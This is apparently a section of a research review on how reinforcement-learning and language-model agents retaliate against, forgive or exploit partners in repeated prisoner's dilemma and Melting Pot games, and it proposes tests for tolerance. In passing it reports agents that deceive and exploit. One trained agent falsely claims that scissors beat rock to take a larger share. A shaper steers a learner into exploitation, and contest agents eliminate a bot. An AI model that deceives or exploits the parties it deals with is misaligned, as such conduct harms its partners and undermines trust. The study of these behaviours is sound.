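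When both agents received the same noisy information, they ended up defecting. When they received separate readings with the same amount of noise, they cooperated with each other, but often also with a player that always defected. Reciprocity was also much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being an older version of itself. This fits Weis and colleagues' finding that their learners stopped cooperating once they knew whom they were playing.

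These tests can't distinguish a tolerant agent from one that retaliates permanently after a single defection. In a 10-round game, both tit-for-tat and grim trigger defect nine times against always-defect and never against always-cooperate. Baker warns that agents that learn something like tit-for-tat may fail to recover from an error.

### What the fixed strategies teach

Weis and colleagues examined individual episodes partway through training in the mixed pool, before the agents had converged. Agents trained with either algorithm began by trying to extort the co-player. Their cooperation with other learners then rose. If the co-player was a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate the way tit-for-tat does, the agents mostly defected for the rest of the episode.

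The pool rewards this behavior. Under the condition that Wolfe and Plotkin derived for forgiveness, cooperating more increases an agent's payoff here only if the partner's chance of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher after cooperation than after defection. Few random strategies are that responsive. Averaged over a long game, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against only about 7% of the fixed strategies in the pool.

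The fixed strategies also make it worthwhile to test a friendly partner by defecting. If a fixed strategy has cooperated for many rounds with an agent that has never defected, the agent still doesn't know how it reacts to defection. On average, a random strategy cooperates half the time with a steady defector, which earns the agent 1 point a round, as much as mutual cooperation. If the partner retaliates, the agent can usually return to cooperation, since the partner remembers only one round. Such tests can lose points against the other learners in the pool, but they are worthwhile against the fixed half.

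*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), on language models trained in such games, treats it as a strength when an agent stops cooperating after evidence that its co-player is uncooperative. Whether such an agent is tolerant depends on how much evidence it needs before it stops. The fixed strategies give it little practice with partners that lapse after long cooperation. If the agent always cooperates, only about 1 in 100 fixed strategies will cooperate for the first fifty rounds, and about 1 in 5,100 will do so and then defect in round 51. On average, half of those that defect then would cooperate again in round 52.

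The learners may provide more practice, because they sample their moves and will sometimes defect by accident. But the theory that Weis and colleagues develop for PPI doesn't guarantee how an agent will respond. In their idealized equilibrium, each agent's predictions are correct for the games that actually occur, but its predictions about what follows actions that nobody takes can be anything. Two PPI agents that always cooperated with each other could believe anything about what follows a defection, apart from what the random strategies had taught them.

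### Change between episodes

A learner in the mixed pool meets partners whose policies change, but only between episodes. Within an episode, the co-player may adapt to what the agent does, but its policy stays the same. A2C agents update their weights after a batch of 4,096 games. PPI agents keep the same network for 20,000 games, and each new network also trains on all the earlier games, so by the last cycle the newest 20,000 games make up less than 3% of the 780,000 in its training data.

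The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues come closer to encountering a policy shift, because their memory spans several updates of the naive learner. Those updates still respond to how the agents played. When a developer replaces a partner in round 51, the partner's behavior may change abruptly, for reasons unrelated to the other agent.

Recovery can also come from further training. Wolfe and Plotkin report that a population whose members learn at different speeds can return to cooperation after a disturbance, and they prove that a population with uniform speeds can't. The players in their model recover by revising their strategies over many learning steps, whereas a deployed agent with frozen weights can rely only on what it has already learned and how well it can adapt within the episode.

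### An experiment with a switch in mid-episode

Weis and colleagues report no test in which a co-player's policy changes abruptly partway through an episode, and neither do Meulemans and colleagues or Baker. Such a test would take little compute with agents like those of Weis and colleagues, because its main part needs no new training. The researchers would freeze two learners that cooperate with each other, let them play, and change one of them at a random round between 40 and 60. The other would keep its memory of the episode and would not be told of the change. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a similar switch, with a language model as the player.

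| Change to the co-player | Tolerant response | Hair-trigger response |
|---|---|---|
| One forced defection, after which the same network plays on | Returns to cooperation within a few rounds | Defects until the end |
| A cooperative learner from another training run, with an empty memory | Resumes cooperation once the newcomer cooperates | Defects after the newcomer's first defection |
| Always defect | Stops cooperating after a few rounds | Stops cooperating at once |
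| The extorter that cooperates 80% of the time | Cooperates, but withholds enough to make extortion unprofitable | Defects until the end |

The newcomer with an empty memory is most like a software update. It would treat the next round as the first of a new game, and partway through training these agents started games by trying to extort their partners. If they still do this at the end of training, an updated agent might defect against a partner its predecessor had cooperated with for fifty rounds, even though both versions had the same kind of training.

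A further comparison would show whether agents need practice with such changes. One group would train in the original pool, and another in a pool where each fixed strategy draws new probabilities at a random round partway through an episode. If only the second group recovered from the switches, variety among partners would not be enough to teach tolerance of policy shifts. Both groups would need many seeds, since A2C runs that differed only in their seed sometimes ended in cooperation and sometimes in defection.

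## Language-model agents facing partners that change

A language model can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any training for it. Researchers describe the payoffs in text, add the history of moves and ask the model for its next move. The model's response to a defection depends on the text it learned from, its developer's later training and the prompt. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so any adjustment to the partner is in-context adaptation.

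### GPT-4 after one defection

An early test comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated after that defection. Changing the order of the options, their names or the unit of the payoffs made no difference.

This looks like grim trigger, but the test can't distinguish a grudge from the exploitation of a defenseless partner. The program never retaliated, so defecting in every round was also the most profitable reply. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the prompt revealed the program's plan in advance.

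Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it began cooperating again in round 3. It resumed cooperation after a defection only when the prompt included this explanation.

### Forgiveness rates in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs. Most of them mixed language models with programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, usually 10%, and the prompt stated this chance. The models were shown the history of the current match but nothing from earlier ones.

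One tournament contained only three language models, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The table shows how often each model cooperated after three kinds of round. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the average number of rounds that two copies of the model would need to return to mutual cooperation after one defected by mistake, if their choices depended only on the previous round.

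| Model | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |

Matches in this tournament lasted just under ten rounds on average, so two Gemini copies would rarely have had time to recover.

These rates also depend heavily on the opponents. In a tournament with the same 10% chance of a match ending after each round, but with mostly fixed programs as opponents, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 15.5% of the rounds in which its partner alone had defected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash after 3.4%. These figures rose to 23.4% and 11.0% in a tournament where the researchers put a random player back into the population after every phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the rise as adaptation to a noisy environment.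 A different mix of opponents is a more likely explanation, because the models could not carry any experience from one match to the next.

When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, making games shorter on average, Gemini's rate fell to 1.7% while GPT-4o mini's rose to 18.5%. Gemini's drop fits the earlier calculation that forgiveness is worth less in short games.

### Newer models

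*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and measured how often each cooperated right after its partner cooperated or defected. The rates combine results from many opponents and several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
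|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |

Affonso compares the Claude models to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because the Gemini models forgive less than 3% of defections. But tit-for-tat would score 0% in the last column too, since it differs from grim trigger only once the partner has returned to cooperation, and these averages don't isolate that case. Nor is 3% a firm cutoff, since Affonso groups GPT-4.1 with the Claude models despite its 1.5%.

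The column for cooperation gives limited evidence about whether a model holds grudges, because an agent that did would often defect against partners that had just cooperated. But the prompt announced the number of rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the tenth. A model that does this can score at most about 89% in that column (eight rounds out of nine), even if it never holds a grudge. Part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models therefore comes from the last round. The estimates for the strongest models are also imprecise, because each of them played each opponent only once per game.

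Claude 3 Haiku's forgiveness rate of 63% and Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% come from different games against different opponents, so they don't show that Claude models became less forgiving. The Opus rate includes games against an opponent that always defects, where forgiveness only loses points.

### A partner that switches strategy

Replacing one model with another can be a large policy shift. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%.

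One study tested how language models respond when a partner switches strategy partway through a game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani replaced one classic strategy with another in the middle of a match. They compared the best-performing model with ten people:

| Player | Rounds to recover after the switch | Cooperation after the switch | Average payoff |
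|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| People | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |

The model seems to have adapted faster, but the evidence is weak. The paper's introduction describes the models as slower than people, and its discussion describes people as cooperating more after the switch, which contradicts the table. The reported payoff is also too high. With the study's 5/3/1/0 payoffs, a player that cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can earn at most 3.66 a round, even if its partner always cooperates, so the payoff column must cover different rounds or contain an error.

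When a cooperative partner switched to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. This reported recovery is hard to interpret as tolerance, because if the partner was still defecting, rising cooperation meant that the models were letting it exploit them.

### How much depends on the prompt

A single sentence about mistakes changed GPT-4's response, and assigning it a personality can have a larger effect. In the five-round games of *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two players prompted to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100% of the time. When one player was selfish instead, cooperation fell below 20%. Fair-minded and selfish players both rarely cooperated again after a round of mutual defection.

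The prompt also matters when a model writes a complete strategy in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Bolívar asked models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and let them compete in small populations, where successful strategies spread. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of simulations, and in 24% when Bolívar reversed 10% of moves at random. Without this noise, asking the model to critique and rewrite its strategies raised the figure from 2% to 23%.

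A formatting error can provoke retaliation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes ten-round games with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If the software can't read a model's answer after one retry, it records a defection, so the partner can't tell a formatting error from an unprovoked defection.

A developer could simply instruct a model to reciprocate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat means copying the partner's last move. But the model did not cooperate reliably in two bargaining games, where it had to work out what counted as cooperation and defection.

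### Training a language model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained language models by reinforcement learning in all three games, each lasting ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the moves A and B so that the models couldn't rely on the name of the game. In the second game, two players divide hats, books and balls whose values are public. In the third, the players exchange messages and then divide coins whose value to each player is private.

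Ordinary training, in which each model played a copy of itself and maximized its own reward, produced greedy behavior in every game with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out partly cooperative but lost that cooperation during training.

The remedy was Advantage Alignment, an existing method that adds a term to the training signal. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than expected. If A₁ is the agent's own advantage and A₂ its partner's, the credit for the agent's move in round t is

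A₁(t) + β·γ·A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k)·A₁(k)].

The sum is positive if the agent has done well recently and negative if it has done badly. The agent therefore earns credit for helping a partner after good rounds and hurting that partner after bad ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's only earlier round had an advantage of 2, the move's credit is −1 + 2.43 = 1.43, and training encourages it. If that earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, and training discourages it. Recent rounds count for more, so one good round outweighs an equally bad round before it, which allows for forgiveness.

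During training, an agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B played half its games against its current self and half against earlier versions. Piche and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the method, and the table shows the average reward per round when the agents played one another.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Dividing coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
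| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the added term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, every run ended in greedy behavior even though the agents still met their earlier versions, so the pool of earlier versions did not produce cooperation by itself. The pool helped only in the item game, and only together with the added term. Even with the full method, two of eight runs became greedy.

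### Resistance to exploitation and return to cooperation

The successful agents resisted exploitation fairly well. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round to an always-defect player. In the item game, they earned 82.0 to a greedy player's 86.5, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 to the greedy player's 141.7. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7.

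A harder test is a partner that learns to exploit the agent. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, and trained a new Qwen agent against it in the coin game. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to take a growing share. Rock-paper-scissors decided whose coins were worth more, and the new agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. When they instead trained a new agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

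The evidence that these agents resume cooperation consists of sample games. In one prisoner's dilemma game, the agent answered a defection by defecting in round 3, then cooperated in rounds 4 and 5 after its partner had returned to cooperation. In an item game, the agent retaliated for two rounds, then cooperated again after its partner did. Piche and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so the samples show only that the agents can resume cooperation after a defection.

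In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of Gemma-2-2B in 20-round games to show what can happen to a language model that keeps learning from a partner. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every game. The other, the learning-aware shaper, updated only after a series of five games.

Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, and each earned 1 point a round. When a naive learner faced a shaper, the learner earned 0.10 and the shaper earned 3.96. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The learner kept cooperating through this gradual shift, although it would have earned more by always defecting. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the actions.

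Shaping can also benefit the learner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, both players cooperated. But they did not test whether an exploited learner would defend itself later, or whether it would accept a shaper that returned to cooperation.

### Pools and snapshots in 2026

Some newer work trains language models with partners that don't change. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model played team games. In one setup it learned alongside frozen teammates against a fixed, stronger opponent, and in another it played every position itself. After 40 training steps, the two setups had nearly equal win rates, 68.1% and 68.6%. With longer training, the model with frozen teammates did better in games it had never played. This supports training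 a model with partners other than itself, but win rates don't measure how the model treats a teammate that fails to do its part.

*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses opponents that keep changing. Its agents adapt by revising written descriptions of their skills instead of their weights. Before adopting a revision, an agent tests the old and new versions against saved snapshots of its opponents' past strategies, and it switches only if the gain is large enough. These agents made far fewer changes than those using a comparison method and ended closer to equilibrium. Such a rule could prevent an agent from overreacting to one odd game, but it governs only when the agent revises its skills. The agent's response to a defection within a game would still depend on the skill it was using.

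### Pretraining as a source of partner diversity

Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, including accounts of betrayal and reconciliation. Weis and colleagues suggest that this variety could do for language models what the mixed pool did for their small networks, but they did not test the idea. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because when they removed the fixed strategies, they also removed the initial training on games between such strategies.

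Pretraining seems to supply some of the necessary skills. In about three quarters of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled, the models discussed their opponent's behavior or likely strategy. But a model can apply the standard answer without checking that it fits. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo identified an unnamed prisoner's dilemma and chose tit-for-tat. When the researchers reversed the payoffs so that both players did better by defecting, GPT-4o still cooperated in the first round 30% of the time, and 65% of the time when it reasoned before choosing. Mistral Nemo cooperated at least 85% of the time either way.

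Unlike training against a pool of partners, pretraining rewards a model for predicting how someone in a story responds to betrayal, whether or not that response is wise.

The strongest evidence against relying on pretraining alone comes from Piche and colleagues. Their models had all learned from large amounts of human text and could see the earlier rounds, yet ordinary training for reward against copies of themselves made them greedy, despite whatever variety pretraining had supplied. They may have stopped cooperating for the same reason as the agents in the mixed-pool experiment, which stopped once they had no need to identify their partner. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

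A direct test would train the same language model twice with ordinary reinforcement learning, once against copies of itself and once in a mixed pool of partners. If cooperation survived only in the mixed pool, pretraining would not substitute for varied partners. The forced defection test proposed earlier for small networks would then show whether the agents that still cooperated were tolerant.

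## Tests that separate tolerance from hair-trigger retaliation

An agent's total score can't show whether the agent is tolerant, because it can earn the same total by forgiving partners that reciprocate or by exploiting partners that never retaliate. A test of tolerance therefore has to pair the agent with several kinds of partner and report the results for each kind separately. DeepMind's Melting Pot offers much of what such a test needs, although its designers had the broader aim of measuring how well agents deal with partners they have never met.

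### How Melting Pot works

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced the method. A game world with its map and rules is a "substrate", and a set of ready-made partners, or bots, is a "background population". Together they make a scenario, which researchers use only for testing:

1. Train a population of agents in the game world by any method, without access to the bots.
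2. Freeze the agents, so that they can adapt only from what they see during play.
3. Put some of them into a scenario with the bots and record the agents' average reward, leaving out what the bots earn.
4. Rescale the result so that 0 is the score of the worst agent and 1 the score of the best. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually one that trained on that very scenario.

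In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and must deal with a few unfamiliar bots. In others, one or a few tested agents join a group of bots that has its own way of behaving. To make bots with complicated behavior, Agapiou and colleagues trained a network to pursue simple goals and wrote a short script that switches between the goals when certain events occur.

One version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma takes place on a map. Two players walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires a beam at the other, both receive payoffs based on what they are carrying, and then they start collecting again. The payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, but each player starts with one resource of each color. A player who has added five green ones therefore counts as cooperating with probability 6/7, and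 two such players earn 2.84 points each instead of 3. Players can't see what the other is carrying, so an agent has to judge its partner from the payoffs and from the resources it sees the partner collect.

### Partners that call for opposite responses

The two-player game has ten scenarios. In three of them the partner always cooperates, always defects, or does one or the other depending on the draw. The other seven bear more directly on tolerance:

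| Partner | Advice from Agapiou and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperate, because testing the partner ends cooperation for good |
| Grim trigger that allows one defection | Cooperate, because the agent can't know that one defection is free |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, and forgive to break cycles of retaliation |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional unprovoked defections | Forgive even more readily |
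| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Play grim trigger or tit-for-tat |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Punish, then cooperate once the partner does so consistently |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat with occasional defections | The same, but more generously |

Grim trigger is thus good advice for one partner and bad advice for several others. A calculation in the ordinary 50-round game, without the map, shows how much this matters. Suppose one partner plays tit-for-tat and slips once, in round 11. Another cooperates for 25 rounds and then always defects. A third defects until the agent defects, then starts playing tit-for-tat with a cooperative move. These are the totals for three agents, including tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row:

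| Partner | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips once | 73 | 130 | 147 |
| Switches to defection | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Exploits until punished | 53 | 121 | 141 |

The partner that switches to defection barely separates the agents, and grim trigger does slightly better on that test than the most forgiving agent. The partner that defects once by mistake separates them clearly, since grim trigger earns half as much as tit-for-two-tats. The partner that exploits until punished requires an agent to retaliate and then stop, so it exposes both agents that never retaliate and agents that never return to cooperation.

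Averaging in other scenarios can cancel out these differences. Agapiou and colleagues note that the optimal strategy against a partner that always cooperates is to always defect. Over 50 rounds, this gains 100 points, more than the 74 points by which grim trigger trails tit-for-two-tats when the partner slips. An agent that tests its partners, exploits the defenseless ones and never forgives the others can therefore still score well on average.

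### Harmless switches in coordination games

Melting Pot also includes partners whose policy changes without harming anyone. In one game with three colors, players who meet each earn a point if they have collected the same color. In three of its eight-player scenarios, one agent joins seven bots that all favor one color and later all switch to another. In a two-player scenario, the partner often changes color after some number of meetings.

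In a variant of this game, the colors are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and in one scenario the bots switch from the 3-point color to a less valuable one. Both sides then earn less, but an agent that sticks to the 3-point color earns almost nothing.

Nobody can gain by retaliating in these games, so a high score isn't evidence of restraint, just as fast recovery wasn't in the cooking tasks. The scenarios are still useful for comparison. If an agent adapts quickly to a change of color but stops cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner after an unexpected defection, its problem is probably how it responds to such defections rather than a failure to notice change.

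Melting Pot tests harmless policy shifts and the temptation to retaliate, but in separate games. None of its ten prisoner's dilemma scenarios has a cooperative partner that switches to a different cooperative policy.

### Early baselines

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained versions that maximized the group's average reward. These did worse than the selfish agents overall but better in a few games, including variants of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

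A summary score can mislead, as it did in a game called Coins. All the algorithms seemed to do well, but only because they were compared with a random agent that scored very low. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### Hypothetical Minds, scenario by scenario

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, published scores for all ten prisoner's dilemma scenarios. Their agent uses GPT-4 to write hypotheses about its partner's strategy in plain language. It predicts the partner's next choice from each hypothesis and updates that hypothesis's value V by

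V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent plans with it until its value drops below 0.7 again.

Under this rule, a hypothesis loses value faster than it gains it. Starting from zero, it needs four correct predictions in a row to reach 0.7. One wrong prediction lowers even a perfect value of 1 to 0.4, and the hypothesis then needs two correct ones to get back to 0.7. If no other hypothesis qualifies in the meantime, the agent plans with its latest guess. A single slip by the partner can therefore make the agent stop relying on a well-supported hypothesis, and whether it retaliates then depends on GPT-4's next guess.

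The table compares the agent with ReAct, a simpler way of prompting the same model to reason before it acts, and with OPRE, one of the Melting Pot baseline algorithms.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
| Always defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| One or the other | 40.6 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Grim trigger | 31.6 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Grim trigger, one defection allowed | 27.8 | 30.7 | 38.1 |
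| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional defections | 46.7 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| The same, with occasional defections | 45.3 | 36.6 | 46.7 |
| Average | 40.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

Hypothetical Minds and ReAct have nearly the same average but do well with different partners. Hypothetical Minds earned 17 points more than ReAct with tit-for-tat, and Cross and colleagues report that it showed some forgiveness where the other language-model agents fell into cycles of retaliation. But it earned 7.5 points less with the partner that switches to defection, perhaps because it kept cooperating too long. The averages are close partly by chance, since each score comes from only five episodes and the "one or the other" row depends on which partner the agent drew. Without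 that row, the averages are 40.8 and 37.1.

OPRE has the highest average, yet it seems to have cooperated very little. It earned only slightly more with tit-for-tat than with a partner that always defects. If both players add five resources before each meeting, mutual cooperation yields 2.84 points and mutual defection 1.41, so a cooperative agent should have earned about twice as much with tit-for-tat as with the defector. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE led because it collected resources more efficiently, and they note that fixed rules such as always defecting can score well in this game. OPRE also scored higher when the tit-for-tat partner was noisy, as a steady defector would if the noise sometimes makes the partner cooperate by mistake.

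Hypothetical Minds also did poorly with grim trigger. Its score with that partner was closer to its score with an unconditional defector than to its score with tit-for-tat, so it probably defected early in most episodes and never got cooperation back.

These scores describe a GPT-4 version from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) tested the same design at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied the player's last move. The agent did well with Llama 3, but with GPT-4o it often misread the copying as an attempt to beat its previous move and did worse than chance. Tit-for-tat also copies the other player's last move, so an agent that makes this mistake in the prisoner's dilemma could mistake a partner's fair replies for aggression.

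### The 2023 contest

A 2023 contest drew more than 600 participants, who submitted agents for four Melting Pot games, including an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning agents followed hand-written rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, they collected red resources whenever they could see any, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. The winner had the lowest estimated ability at this game among the eight submissions that Trivedi and colleagues analyzed in detail, but it made up for this in other games. In a game about territory, the same team's agents fired a beam in a set pattern to recognize one another, then attacked players that didn't do the same.

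High-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards. In one recorded game, two agents eliminated the only bot and then shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately and used measures that include everyone's welfare.

The contest provides little evidence about policy shifts. The prisoner's dilemma scenarios that teams could practice on included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and grim-trigger bots, but no partner that defected by mistake or changed its policy. One team's agents tried to cooperate until partners had defected against them five times, then defected permanently. That limit might have helped with partners that defect by mistake, but the practice scenarios didn't test this.

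A successor contest in 2024 tested language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based environment. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the contest again placed agents in unseen scenarios, so they had to work out during play what cooperation meant in each one.

### A direct test

The mid-episode switch proposed earlier for small networks could serve as a test for any agent if the co-player were always the same. The co-player starts as a tit-for-tat program. At a random round it switches, without notice, to one of three policies:

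- The harmless policy defects once, like an update that starts cautiously, and then plays tit-for-tat.
- The cooperative policy also defects once, but then always cooperates.
- The exploitative policy defects in every remaining round.

All three look the same in the round of the switch. Games without a switch show how often an agent defects anyway. Four measures then describe the agent's response:

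| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation | The share of games in which the agent defects within three rounds after the switch, minus the share in the same rounds of games without a switch |
| Rounds until cooperation resumes | The rounds from the switch to the start of three rounds of mutual cooperation in a row, with a separate count of games where this never happens |
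| Co-player's loss | What the co-player would have earned if the agent had kept cooperating, minus what it earned |
| Loss to exploiters | What the agent would have earned by defecting right after the switch, minus what it earned |

No single measure is enough. An agent that retaliates once and then makes peace, which was often the best response in the earlier worked example, would do poorly on the chance of retaliation but well on the second measure. The co-player's loss matters most with the cooperative policy, because an agent that exploits a defenseless partner scores well itself. The fourth measure detects agents that would forgive anything.

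Researchers would need about 60 games of each kind per agent to reliably tell a 10% chance of retaliation from a 30% chance, whereas each Hypothetical Minds score comes from five episodes.

Tests of language models need extra precautions. The prompt should keep the defection visible. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the prompt contains only the ten most recent rounds, so a model could seem to forgive after ten rounds because the defection is no longer in the text. The prompt also shouldn't mention mistakes, since mentioning them changed how GPT-4 played. Researchers should also vary the chance that the game continues, because forgiveness is worth more in longer games. GPT-4 does not respond to that chance, according to earlier findings cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026).

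Asking the agent what it expects its partner to do next would also help. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) does this in a guessing game with 50 rounds per match, scoring both the agent's play and its forecasts, which it compares with the opponent's true probabilities. In the switch test, forecasts would distinguish an agent that defects because it wrongly expects more defections from one that expects cooperation and defects to exploit it. The first agent might need better evidence or more practice with slips, while the second has the wrong incentives.

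### Two agents with the same average

This small example shows what can't be seen from an average. Suppose each agent plays five games, and in each game the co-player switches policy with six rounds left, counting the round of the switch. The new policy is harmless in two games, cooperative in one and exploitative in two. The tolerant agent forgives one defection but defects for good after a second. The hair-trigger agent plays grim trigger, so it defects for good after the first.

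| New policy | Games | Tolerant agent, points per game | Hair-trigger agent, points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| Exploitative | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Average over five games | | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The hair-trigger agent loses 6 points in each harmless game because the co-player retaliates. It makes up for this mainly by exploiting the cooperative policy, which never retaliates. The four measures tell the two agents apart:

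| Measure | Tolerant agent | Hair-trigger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliates against the harmless or cooperative policy | 0 of 3 games | 3 of 3 games |
| Rounds until cooperation resumes with those policies | 1 | Never |
| Co-player's loss, harmless policy | 0 | 11 |
| Co-player's loss, cooperative policy | 0 | 15 |
| Loss to the exploitative policy | 1 | 0 |

The tolerant agent gives up one point to each exploiter, but its harmless partners earn 20 points instead of 9, and its cooperative partner earns 20 instead of 5. The mix of games determines which agent has the better average. With more harmless switches, the tolerant agent would lead, and with more cooperative or exploitative switches, the hair-trigger agent would. A result reported only as an average therefore also reflects the researchers' choice of partners.

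### What researchers have already run

Published experiments cover several parts of this test. Melting Pot includes a partner that cooperates and then defects, as in the exploitative switch, and Singh and colleagues tried a similar switch with language models. GPT-4 played against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. This resembles the cooperative switch, but the program defected in the first round, before there was any cooperation to restore. The PACE and CooT experiments replaced one harmless partner with another, in games where retaliation brings no benefit.

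*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closest to testing both retaliation and forgiveness after a period of cooperation. Two agents repeatedly choose a number, and the paper's equations fit a profit for the first agent of

x₁ × (15 − x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ is its own number and x₂ the other's. The pair earns most if both choose 3.75. In a single round, selfish players would both choose 5, and the most profitable reply to 3.75 is 5.625. In round 6, the experimenters forced one agent to choose 5.625, and the other responded with 5. In round 7, they lowered the first agent's number to 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75.

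The agent retaliated and then resumed cooperation, as a tolerant agent might. But this was one sequence at a fixed round, and the offender apologized generously. It chose 2.5 instead of 3.75, giving up about 6 of the 28 points it would have earned from ordinary cooperation. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have forgiven a partner that just went back to 3.75, as a partner would after a slip.

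Other work measures only the first reaction to a defection. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models defected 80% to 100% of the time against co-players that had defected in the previous round. Like Affonso's averages, this figure is consistent with both tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

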